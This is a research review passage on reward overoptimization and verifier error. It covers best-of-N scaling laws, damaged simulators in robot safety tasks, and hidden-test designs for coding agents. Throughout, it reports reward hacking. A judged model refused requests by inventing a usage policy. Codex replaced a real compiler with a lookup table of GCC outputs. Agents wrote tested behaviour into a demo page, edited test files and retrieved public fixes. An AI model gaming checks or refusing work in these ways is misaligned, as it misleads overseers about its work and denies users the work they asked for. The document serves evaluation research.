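Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The proxy comes from M pairwise comparisons, selection may move the distribution by at most K nats, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. No selection rule can then gain more than

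σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms in the minimum have separate proofs. For the first, a rule within K nats of blind sampling gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum over those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues construct selection rules that come within a constant factor of the ceiling.

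The useful amount of search therefore depends on the verifier's training data. Once K reaches about log(pM), more candidates add nothing. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the largest useful N grows at most in proportion to M. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

To test the rule, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and, for each M, took the highest gold gain at any N. Among ten of the smallest proxies, a fit on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, barely more than log M at 99.0%, but well above √M at 80.3% and M at 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, a paired test favoured √(log M) over log M.

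The theory doesn't explain why G falls. The ceiling is flat beyond log(pM), and the proxy in the proof is the average gold reward given the comparisons. This proxy doesn't overstate gold reward on average, and searching harder against it never lowers G. The decline in the 2022 curves therefore requires a proxy with a worse kind of error.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) fix several weaknesses in the original design. They average the scores of two gold models built on different model families, and they vary the amount of training data so that proxies from different families are equally accurate. They also put all scores on one scale, set by a shared pool of reference answers, so that G can be subtracted from V. As a summary, they report 1 − ΔG/ΔV, the share of the proxy's gain that is not matched by a gain in the gold score. They compute this only when V has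 risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation, because the ratio is unstable for small gains.

With best-of-n, proxies from the generator's own family overrated its answers by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than other proxies did. This difference was present at n = 1 and hardly changed up to n = 256, so subtracting the gap at n = 1 removes most of it. In one pairing of generator and proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the proxy-score gain not supported by ground truth under reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-n. A list of exploits found in training is therefore a poor guide to what selection will find with fixed weights.

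### Damaging a good verifier

In their robot study, Khattar and colleagues instead added errors to the simulator that serves as the verifier, so they know exactly how its score differs from the gold score.

The 60 cases come from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of a human hand. They cover 20 instructions, each at three levels of difficulty. N is 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 at each decision, and the score weights safety and progress equally. Episodes last up to 200 control steps.

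One kind of damage adds random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted position of objects. In the other two, Khattar and colleagues change the simulated arm's motor strength, friction and similar settings so that it responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. They restore the true state before the robot moves, so the damage can affect only the choice. The undamaged simulator uses the same scoring formula, so the injected error is the only possible source of a gap.

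| Setting | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 60 cases, three damaged verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60 cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Human safety, top level, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, lowest level, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
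| Soda handover, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Banana placement, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all 60 cases, the damage eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the possible reduction in violations.

The last four rows call for more caution because Khattar and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, and with this many groups, error types and values of N, some drops will occur by chance. When they reran the two comparisons with the over-strong arm using 18 episodes per case instead of 10, the human-safety decline persisted (77% to 64%), but the obstacle-avoidance result was weaker. These are also the two groups where the verifier's average score fell, so they are not clear cases of V rising while G falls. Obstacle avoidance with position noise comes closer to that pattern. Between N = 30 and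 N = 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the clean reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions from 16 to 10 out of 50.

The count of unsafe choices is better evidence about the mechanism. A robot can pick an unsafe movement even when the verifier predicts the violation, if the progress score outweighs the penalty. This could happen with a perfect verifier too. An unsafe choice is *missed* when the verifier predicts no violation but the undamaged simulator shows one.

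Khattar and colleagues counted missed choices in fixed situations by rerunning the selection on the first N of the 75 candidates saved for each decision. They allowed only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. With position noise, missed choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of that rise may come from the way they counted. The count at N = 5 leaves out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe, and these are probably the more dangerous situations. By N = 50, every decision had a candidate that looked safe, so the count included them all. For the two arm errors, which they counted in separate runs at each N, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. No filter on the verifier's own predictions can remove these missed choices.

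### Soft selection and recalibration

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at N = 75. One, soft selection, draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β · score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores within a pool. At β = 0 the choice is uniform, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N.

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations | β |
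| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |
| Position noise | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |

Each row shows a favourable setting out of four, evaluated on the same cases, so the table overstates the method's performance. The best β also depends on the kind of error, which the user of a real verifier wouldn't know.

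Two of the soft-selection figures are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8% with ordinary best-of-75. The differences are only about one standard error, so they could be due to chance. They could also arise because the perfect verifier scores only the next five control steps, and the best movement over that span may not be the best for the task, so even here the gold score is a proxy for safe completion.

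The second remedy, recalibration, changes the relative weight of safety and progress. For each error type, Khattar and colleagues used saved decisions to fit the two weights that gave the selected movement the highest clean reward. With these weights, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% as N increased from 30 to 75 in the human-safety group where search had previously done harm.

The improvement didn't generalise. For the arm errors, the weights were fitted on three cases and tested on the other 57. Compared with soft selection under the original weights, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% for the over-strong arm but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% for the weak arm, with more violations. Under position noise, the fit gave safety a weight of zero, and both safe completions and violations rose, even though fitting and testing used the same 60 cases. The new weights also changed how sharply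 the softmax favoured the top score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting.

### Choosing what to break

For a coding agent, the experimenter could start with a thorough test suite and damage its verdicts. Published error rates suggest how much damage is plausible. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifiers used in training and find that the direction of the errors varies a great deal:

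| Verifier | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

A sensible experiment includes artificial verifiers with a range of error rates as well as real verifiers. For programming problems, *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, along with verifiers built from a benchmark's public and private tests.

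The outcome depends on how the verifier's errors are grouped as well as on their rate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, arrange test results in a grid, with candidates as rows and tests as columns, and flip single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid. They studied training, but the grouping matters for selection too. Suppose 5% of candidates are correct, N is 64, and the system submits a random candidate that passes. If the verifier flips each candidate's verdict with probability 10%, about two thirds of the passing candidates are wrong and G is 32%. If it instead flips all 64 verdicts together on 10% of tasks, G is 87%, because on the other tasks the system submits a correct candidate whenever there is one.

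Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Drawing a new random error each time a program is scored therefore exaggerates the benefit of repetition. If an agent proposes one wrong patch twelve times and each copy has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46%, but it stays at 5% if every copy gets the same result.

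The fix is to make the error a fixed function of the task and the output. *Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge* (2026) checks every step of a construction task. It gives each combination of situation and action a random draw that stays fixed within a noise seed, so every method faces the same errors. A hidden flag records whether any accepted action was invalid. When 1% of invalid actions were accepted, the two methods compared finished 8% and 12% of the longer tasks with at least one invalid action. Of these designs, this one comes closest to what a measurement across task lengths requires.

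Errors can also depend on what the output contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below what models reached with an error-free checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models began writing code with invented outputs. They found that the error rate at the start of training predicted neither result.

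In selection, the damage depends on how often the trigger already appears and how high the verifier scores it. Suppose half of an agent's patches are correct, and 1% are wrong but edit a test file in a way that makes the verifier accept them. If these wrong patches get an ordinary passing score, 98% of passing patches are still correct. If they score higher than any other patch, one of them is selected 47% of the time at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. The verifier accepts the same wrong patches in both cases, so an experimenter who injects an exploit also has to choose how high the verifier scores it.

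Known bugs are good templates for a verifier with known errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) pairs buggy checkers with strict ones. Its buggy mathematics checker accepts an answer if the right number appears anywhere before the final answer, and its buggy code checker accepts programs that print a fake success message. The buggy versions accepted 56% to 87% of wrong test cases, while the strict versions accepted none. A program that searches for weaknesses generated these cases, so the rates are far higher than they would be for a cooperative model's outputs.

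### Checking that the damage is realistic

As well as matching the damaged verifier's average error rate to the real verifier's, the experimenter should score a labelled sample with both and compare how their errors are distributed.

Verifiers can be compared by how much their errors concentrate in particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Zhang identifies vulnerable tasks with little compute by sampling 16 programs per task and flagging those that pass the ordinary tests but fail a much larger set. The resulting score predicted where wrong programs would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, the larger set also rejects some correct programs, and on inspection only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong.

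The labelled sample must also come from the generator under study. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator and only 17% from a strong one. Some labels should go to outputs the verifier scored highest at large N, because labels on average candidates provide little information about errors at the top of the score range.

The most direct check is to run the real verifier at two or three values of N, get gold labels for the winners, and see whether the damaged verifier gives a similar G. Plesner and colleagues compared real judges with flipped test results. A model's best score reached only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, but between 0.854 and 0.893 with 10% of the test results flipped, depending on the pattern of flips. They warn that the judges differed in both the rate and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison can't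 show which was responsible. They also state that their flips do not model persistent blind spots.

### What a synthetic gold score cannot show

The main objection to this approach is that the gold score has errors too. If selection favors outputs that both the verifier and the gold score rate too highly, V and G rise together and the experiment appears to succeed.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its labels. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, models trained against them earned very high gold scores. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. The same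 strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues discovered the strategy by reading the outputs. A frozen model would be less likely to find such an elaborate strategy, but the score curves would not reveal it if one did.

Using several gold scorers is safer than using one, but the benefit grows more slowly than the number of scorers because they can share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed on 91% of a calibration set of answer pairs, and judges from an unrelated family agreed with their average on 85% to 86%. This agreement is reassuring for typical answers but is little evidence about the extreme ones that selection favours. If the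 proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the measured gap is too small, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlated reward models might make the synthetic setting unlike the real one.

Injected errors have a different limit, because the search can exploit only what the experimenter put in. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiment, the search could exploit a misplaced object or a badly modelled arm, but not a flaw in the scoring formula, since the gold score uses the same formula. Trained proxies are better here because they contain mistakes nobody planned. Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores and very different proxy scores, and had a judge describe the differences. The answers with high proxy scores tended to have bulleted key points, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of outside resources, though nobody had designed the proxy to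 reward these features.

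## Using hidden tests as the gold label

For programs, a gold label can be quick to compute without being synthetic. The experimenter writes tests for a task, lets the search use some of them, and grades the selected program on the rest. V is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and G is the share of hidden tests it passes. Both are quick enough to compute for every submission at every N. But the gap between them depends on which tests the experimenter hides as well as on the search, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

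### Splitting the checks

For the coding agent, the procedure could run like this:

1. Write down everything the patch must do, and give all of it to the agent.
2. Write the tests, and note beside each one the requirement it checks. Delete any test that has no such requirement.
3. Choose the tests that the search may run. Store the others outside the agent's environment.
4. Run a reference solution through both suites. It should pass everything.
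5. Run a deliberately bad solution that passes the visible tests. It should fail hidden ones.
6. Let the search finish, copy the submission, and run the hidden tests on the copy.

The second step is the hardest, because specifications leave things out. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, sorts the behaviour that a test can check into stated, implied and incidental. A solution must have the stated behaviour but doesn't need the incidental behaviour, and most disputes are about the implied behaviour. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests imagining several competent developers who have read the specification but not the tests or the original fix, and asking whether all their correct fixes would pass. One of its examples is a bug report about a date widget that crashes on very large years. The hidden test requires the fixed widget to return exactly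 "0-0-0", which the report never mentions.

*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, avoids the problem by treating the original executable as the complete specification. Its tests check only what a user could observe, such as printed output, exit codes and changes to files, so they can't depend on details like the name of a variable. The agent can find out any tested behaviour from the executable.

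Having a language model write the hidden suite is risky. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to write test harnesses from specifications, and none produced a faithful and thorough harness on more than 63% of the tasks. The main faults were checks for things the specification didn't require and checks that mirrored the reference implementation. These tests lower G for honest solutions, which inflates the gap. Step 4 can't catch them because the reference solution passes any test modelled on it. A better check is to run the suite on a second solution, written independently from the specification alone.

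The bad solution guards against the opposite error, where the gap is zero only because the hidden tests are weak. In *Good Tech, Messy Spec*, Veit (2026) built 17 security tasks for coding agents, each with a fix that passes all the visible tests but violates the hidden requirements.

### Keeping hidden results out of the search

Hidden tests can influence an agent that sees only their results. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable software library in a different framework. In six runs, the agents had no access to the 222 hidden tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the test suite and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. In the 11 runs where they used the suite, the agents' code passed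 221 or 222 tests.

In seven of these eleven, however, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused. The agent had written the tested behaviour into a demonstration page, which was possible because the tests ran on that page and never called the library directly. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused library code, the scores did not change. A near-perfect score therefore did not show that the agent had built the library, and the hidden tests were acting as a second verifier rather than a gold label.

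On long tasks, grading can expose hidden tests to the agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) has agents handle a series of requests on the same code. In the first version, the grader ran each request's hidden tests in the agent's own environment and left them there, so the agent could read them while working on later requests. For the two models with clean runs in both conditions, scores were 4 to 5 points higher when the old tests were visible. The second version takes a snapshot of the agent's work before any hidden material enters the environment and grades a throwaway copy. Experiments on task length especially need this precaution, because longer tasks would accumulate more old tests, which would raise G more.

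Answers can also leak from outside the experiment, because many benchmark tasks are real bugs whose fixes are public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. A retrieved fix passes the hidden tests, so V and G agree and the gap does not reveal the leak. The agent's environment should therefore exclude the repository's later history and open internet access.

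An experimenter can also select on the hidden tests by trying ten search settings and reporting the one with the highest G. They then need fresh tests to measure how good that setting is.

### Which tests to hide

The simplest method is to hide some of the existing tests at random. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this for 154 hard programming-contest problems, hiding 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Because the split is random, a program written and selected without using the visible tests should do equally well on both sets. If scores are systematically higher on the visible tests, the agent or the selection process has overfitted to them.

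Suppose each of 16 patches passes any given test 80% of the time, independently, and the search keeps the patch that passes the most of 20 visible tests. On average, the chosen patch passes about 94% of the visible tests but only 80% of the hidden ones. Splitting the tests randomly into visible and hidden sets measures this 14-point gap.

Splitting a test suite into visible and hidden halves has two weaknesses. The hidden half is usually small, and ten tests will miss a bug 60% of the time if it affects 5% of inputs. Both halves also miss anything the original suite fails to test. Three of the solutions that Claude Code submitted in EvilGenie relied on shortcuts that don't hold in general, yet passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

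Writing more cases of the same kind solves the first problem. The experimenter can generate new inputs and compute the right outputs with the reference solution. With 100 hidden tests, the same bug would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time, and the visible suite stays whole. But the blind spots remain if the new inputs come from the same narrow range.

Zhao and colleagues chose the third option for SpecBench, hiding tests that combine features. When the task is to build an SQL database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select rows, join tables and group results. A hidden test might require all three in a single query. Such tests can expose a program whose parts work alone but not together, a failure that neither of the other methods would detect.

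The drawback of combination tests is that a program can show a gap without having been fitted to anything. If each feature works in 95% of the situations where a test uses it, and failures are independent, the program passes 95% of single-feature tests and 77% of five-feature tests, an 18-point gap. Subtracting the gap at N = 1 is therefore essential with these tests.

Ideally, an experimenter should hide both new tests of the same kind as the visible ones and tests that use several parts of the solution together. A lower score on the new tests than on the visible ones indicates that the solution was fitted to those particular visible tests. A further drop on the combined tests indicates that its parts don't work together.

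### SpecBench

The 30 SpecBench tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference program has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. An inner agent (Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode) writes and edits the code, and an outer loop selects which version to work on next. The study took about 2,000 runs and cost about $39,000 in model fees.

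Nearly every agent ended up passing almost all the visible tests, so differences in the gap mostly reflect differences in G. The gap grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which describes bad cases rather than typical ones, rose by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. The biggest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

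Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger programs have more connections between features, though some are easy to split into separate parts. Another explanation is that visible tests get sparser as tasks get longer. Short and long tasks both have about 50 on average, which is roughly ten per thousand lines of reference code for the short tasks and one per thousand for the long ones. Because longer tasks in SpecBench are also less thoroughly tested, an experimenter would have to add visible tests in proportion to task size to isolate the effect of length.

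Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each search step and found that more search did not reliably repair the programs. The typical gap, an average over the middle half of the runs, never reached zero. It started small and grew late in the search with Codex and Claude Code, and it was largest with OpenCode for most of the search. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high throughout and often rose.

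Each search step revises an earlier program instead of drawing an independent candidate, so these curves don't measure the gap against N as defined here. They also show only the gap, so they can't show whether the hidden score fell late in the search.

**Three search strategies.** The outer loop came in three versions. AIDE is a tree search that expands the version with the highest visible score. Linear revises one program again and again and returns the last version. Autoresearch also follows a single line but returns the version that scored best on the visible tests. No strategy was best for every agent:

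- With Claude Code, all three produced gaps of 43 to 48 points.
- With Codex, AIDE gave the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap.
- With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap, and the other two had higher hidden scores.

Comparing Linear with Autoresearch helps isolate the effect of selection, because they differ mainly in whether the visible score decides which version to return. Claude Code's gap was about the same under both, so most of it probably came from how the agent wrote code while it could see the visible tests, and little from choosing a version by its visible score. For Codex, that choice may have mattered more.

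**Individual programs.** The averages combine very different failures, as four programs from the study show.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler, an honest attempt by Codex | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, the version AIDE selected from the same run | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
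| C compiler that Claude wrote under human guidance | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The selected program looked up each input in a 2,900-line table and produced code that printed the stored answer. Codex had built the table by running the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler installed in its environment, and saving their outputs. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, but AIDE chose the table because of its higher visible score. This choice raised V by 44 points and lowered G by 43, which is an absolute decline as defined at the start, although it comes from a single run.

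The database failed for a different reason. Each handler worked on its own, but the handlers didn't share information about columns and joined tables. A query that grouped its results by a column from a joined table failed because the grouping code couldn't find that column.

The human-guided compiler has 186,000 lines. Its developers tested it on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs, and never on SpecBench. It handled valid programs well, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid ones, such as a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture suite doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid programs.

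The 14.5-point gap is probably an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the torture suite, which the compiler passes in full. If it passes all 150, it passes only about 66% of the other 149, and the gap on these unseen tests is about 31 points. For comparison, the median gap for autonomous agents using AIDE on this task was 55 points.

### The earlier study of kernels and algorithms

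An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix to SpecBench, ran longer searches. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each used 100 steps of tree search to try to improve programs. In 43 tasks, the program was a GPU kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics processor. In these tasks, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the gold score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. In another ten tasks, the program was an algorithm for a problem such as scheduling or packing, with a few visible test instances and a larger hidden set.

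Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking when the visible score improved and the gold score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations were reward hacking. For kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one widened from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

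This is the clearest published sign that a longer search widens the gap, but the measure exaggerates the effect in two ways. First, a task can contribute to the gap only after its visible score has improved, so the gap grows as the search finds improvements on more tasks, even if the fraction that carries over stays the same. Second, some genuine improvements would be too small to detect. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training about 1% faster, which timing noise could hide. A better analysis would include only tasks with a visible improvement and report the size of the real one.

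The study also had the model review its own search for signs of exploitation. When it did so after every new best visible score, the share of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithms. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped on kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. These inconsistent results suggest that some of the differences are due to chance.

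### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as gaming of the visible tests. They argue that a genuine solution would have no gap, because the hidden tests require nothing new. This establishes that a program with a gap is wrong somewhere, but not that the visible tests made it wrong, since the agent may simply have failed at a hard task. The human-guided compiler doesn't fit their interpretation well, because its developers never used the SpecBench tests that it supposedly gamed. Zhao and colleagues reply that it had been fitted to the torture suite, which has its own blind spot.

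*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The paper includes one case where inferring reward hacking from this pattern is valid and one where it isn't. The inference is valid in the main task, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can edit both the solution file and the test file. The original test checks the full requirement, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with the problem or the test.

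On ordinary programming problems with at most three visible tests each, a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not necessarily a hack. One program used a general sorting method but failed on lists whose smallest number is above 1. Another, by the same model, compared its input with the lists in the visible tests and returned the stored answers. Both passed the visible tests and were wrong in general, but only the second was a hack. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to separate such cases, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.60 to 0.81). Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also count a program as a hack only if it fails a strict check and a detector finds a known trick in its code.

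The failures in SpecBench seem to come mostly from incomplete work. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits. Missed edge cases and features that didn't work together were much more common. In the case of the SQL database, they write that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

They also found larger gaps in weaker models, which did about as well as the others on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. This trend alone could reflect either a lack of skill or more shortcuts, because a model that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to take a shortcut. But the weaker models' additional failures were mainly features that didn't work together, which favours lack of skill. Jain reports the opposite trend for retrieved fixes, which smarter models are better at finding. Whether failures become more or less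 common as models improve therefore depends on the kind of failure, and a hidden-test gap would miss the kind that Jain describes.

The most direct evidence on what causes the gap comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who kept the hidden suite fixed and varied the visible tests. They gave the agents first single-feature tests, then some tests that combine features, then combinations about as hard as the hidden ones. Adding combinations should close the gap if the agent could build a working program but stops once the visible tests pass, and should leave the gap in place if the task is beyond the agent. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points when they added combinations. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly moved.

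So both explanations appear to be right for some tasks. However, the SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so its 26-point change corresponds to about three tests. The gap is also a poor measure for this experiment because harder visible tests can lower V, which shrinks the gap without improving the program. Comparing G across the three conditions would avoid this problem.

V overstates the program's quality whether the gap comes from a lack of skill or from an exploit, so someone deciding how far to trust a visible score doesn't need to know the cause. The cause does matter for predicting the effect of a wider search. A lack of skill is already present at N = 1, and more candidates may even help by including a program that works, but a rare exploit becomes a bigger danger as N grows.

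### Hidden tests compared with a model judge

Hidden tests may not be the best tool for catching hacks. Gabor and colleagues compared them with a language-model judge that read the problem and the submitted code and classified the approach. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers, which left 145 ordinary problems per agent.

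On the ordinary problems, nine submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified two of them as hacks, three as shortcuts that don't hold in general, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so the number of hidden tests failed gives some evidence of whether a submission was honest. Comparing visible and hidden results also missed three of the five hacks that reviewers confirmed on these problems. Two of the three failed visible tests as well, and the third had changed the testing script but submitted a correct program.

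The GPT-5 judge did much better. It wrongly flagged one legitimate solution on the ordinary problems and, as far as the reviewers could tell, missed no hacks. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little to the judge, and dropped the tests when they evaluated more models. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on a set of tasks prone to reward hacking, where hidden tests flagged 5% and a classifier flagged 14%, although Anthropic did not publish the classifier's accuracy.

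The judge's record is uncertain because the comparison involved only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems. The reviewers also read mainly submissions that some method had already flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in the count. Contest solutions are short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is much larger and the setting is closer to a long task.

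Their result also concerns detecting hacks, not measuring G. A judge that recognises hard-coded answers can't necessarily tell whether an honest program works. The four honest attempts that failed a hidden test count as false alarms in hack detection, but V still overstated their quality, so a measurement of the gap should include them.

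## Getting gold labels that can be trusted for agent tasks

A contest problem has a definite right output for every input, so a grader can determine the gold label G in seconds. Hours of an agent's work in a repository are much harder to judge, and on tasks that long, G is usually the least reliable part of the measurement. Because the gap is V − G, any error in G changes the gap by the same amount.

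### Why long runs are hard to grade

Suppose the coding agent has to add a payments service to an existing product. Two correct versions may use different files, function names and database layouts, so a test written for one will reject the other. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to handle this, used in a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the reference tests to each submission's names and structure before they run. This makes the tests fairer to unusual solutions, but a faulty adaptation could let a wrong solution pass.

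A check of the end state also misses what the agent did along the way. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 very long software tasks, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack. It scores the submitted container and ignores the commands that produced it. Fourteen tasks allow internet access, so an agent could damage something outside the container without lowering its score. FrontierCode catches one kind of side effect by limiting which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change.

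Reviewing attempts by hand also takes a lot of time. Desai and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each of their tasks, and they ran 1,300 attempts. Even if a careful review took only four hours, reviewing every attempt would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

Longer tasks also have more requirements, and the grader can misjudge each one. Even if the error rate per check is small, a correct submission to a long task is more likely to be wrongly failed on at least one check.

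### Errors in the tests themselves

Two rates describe how reliable a gold check is. Its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. (For the pass-or-fail verifier discussed earlier, these were τ and 1 − f.)

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have good values of both, because three engineers had screened each of its 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much worse figure. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

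- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix with a different name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description leaves out. In one case the original change had fixed three bugs, and the description covers only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

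That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Coding agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same set and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

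These audits provide more evidence about sensitivity than about specificity. A test suite that accepts wrong programs makes a task look solved, so an audit of the tasks that o3 failed would rarely find one. The later audit did look for weak tests, and the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. Weak tests are more worrying for an experiment on search. An overly strict test lowers G at every N, perhaps by similar amounts, while a weak test gives a wider search more chances to find a wrong program that passes.

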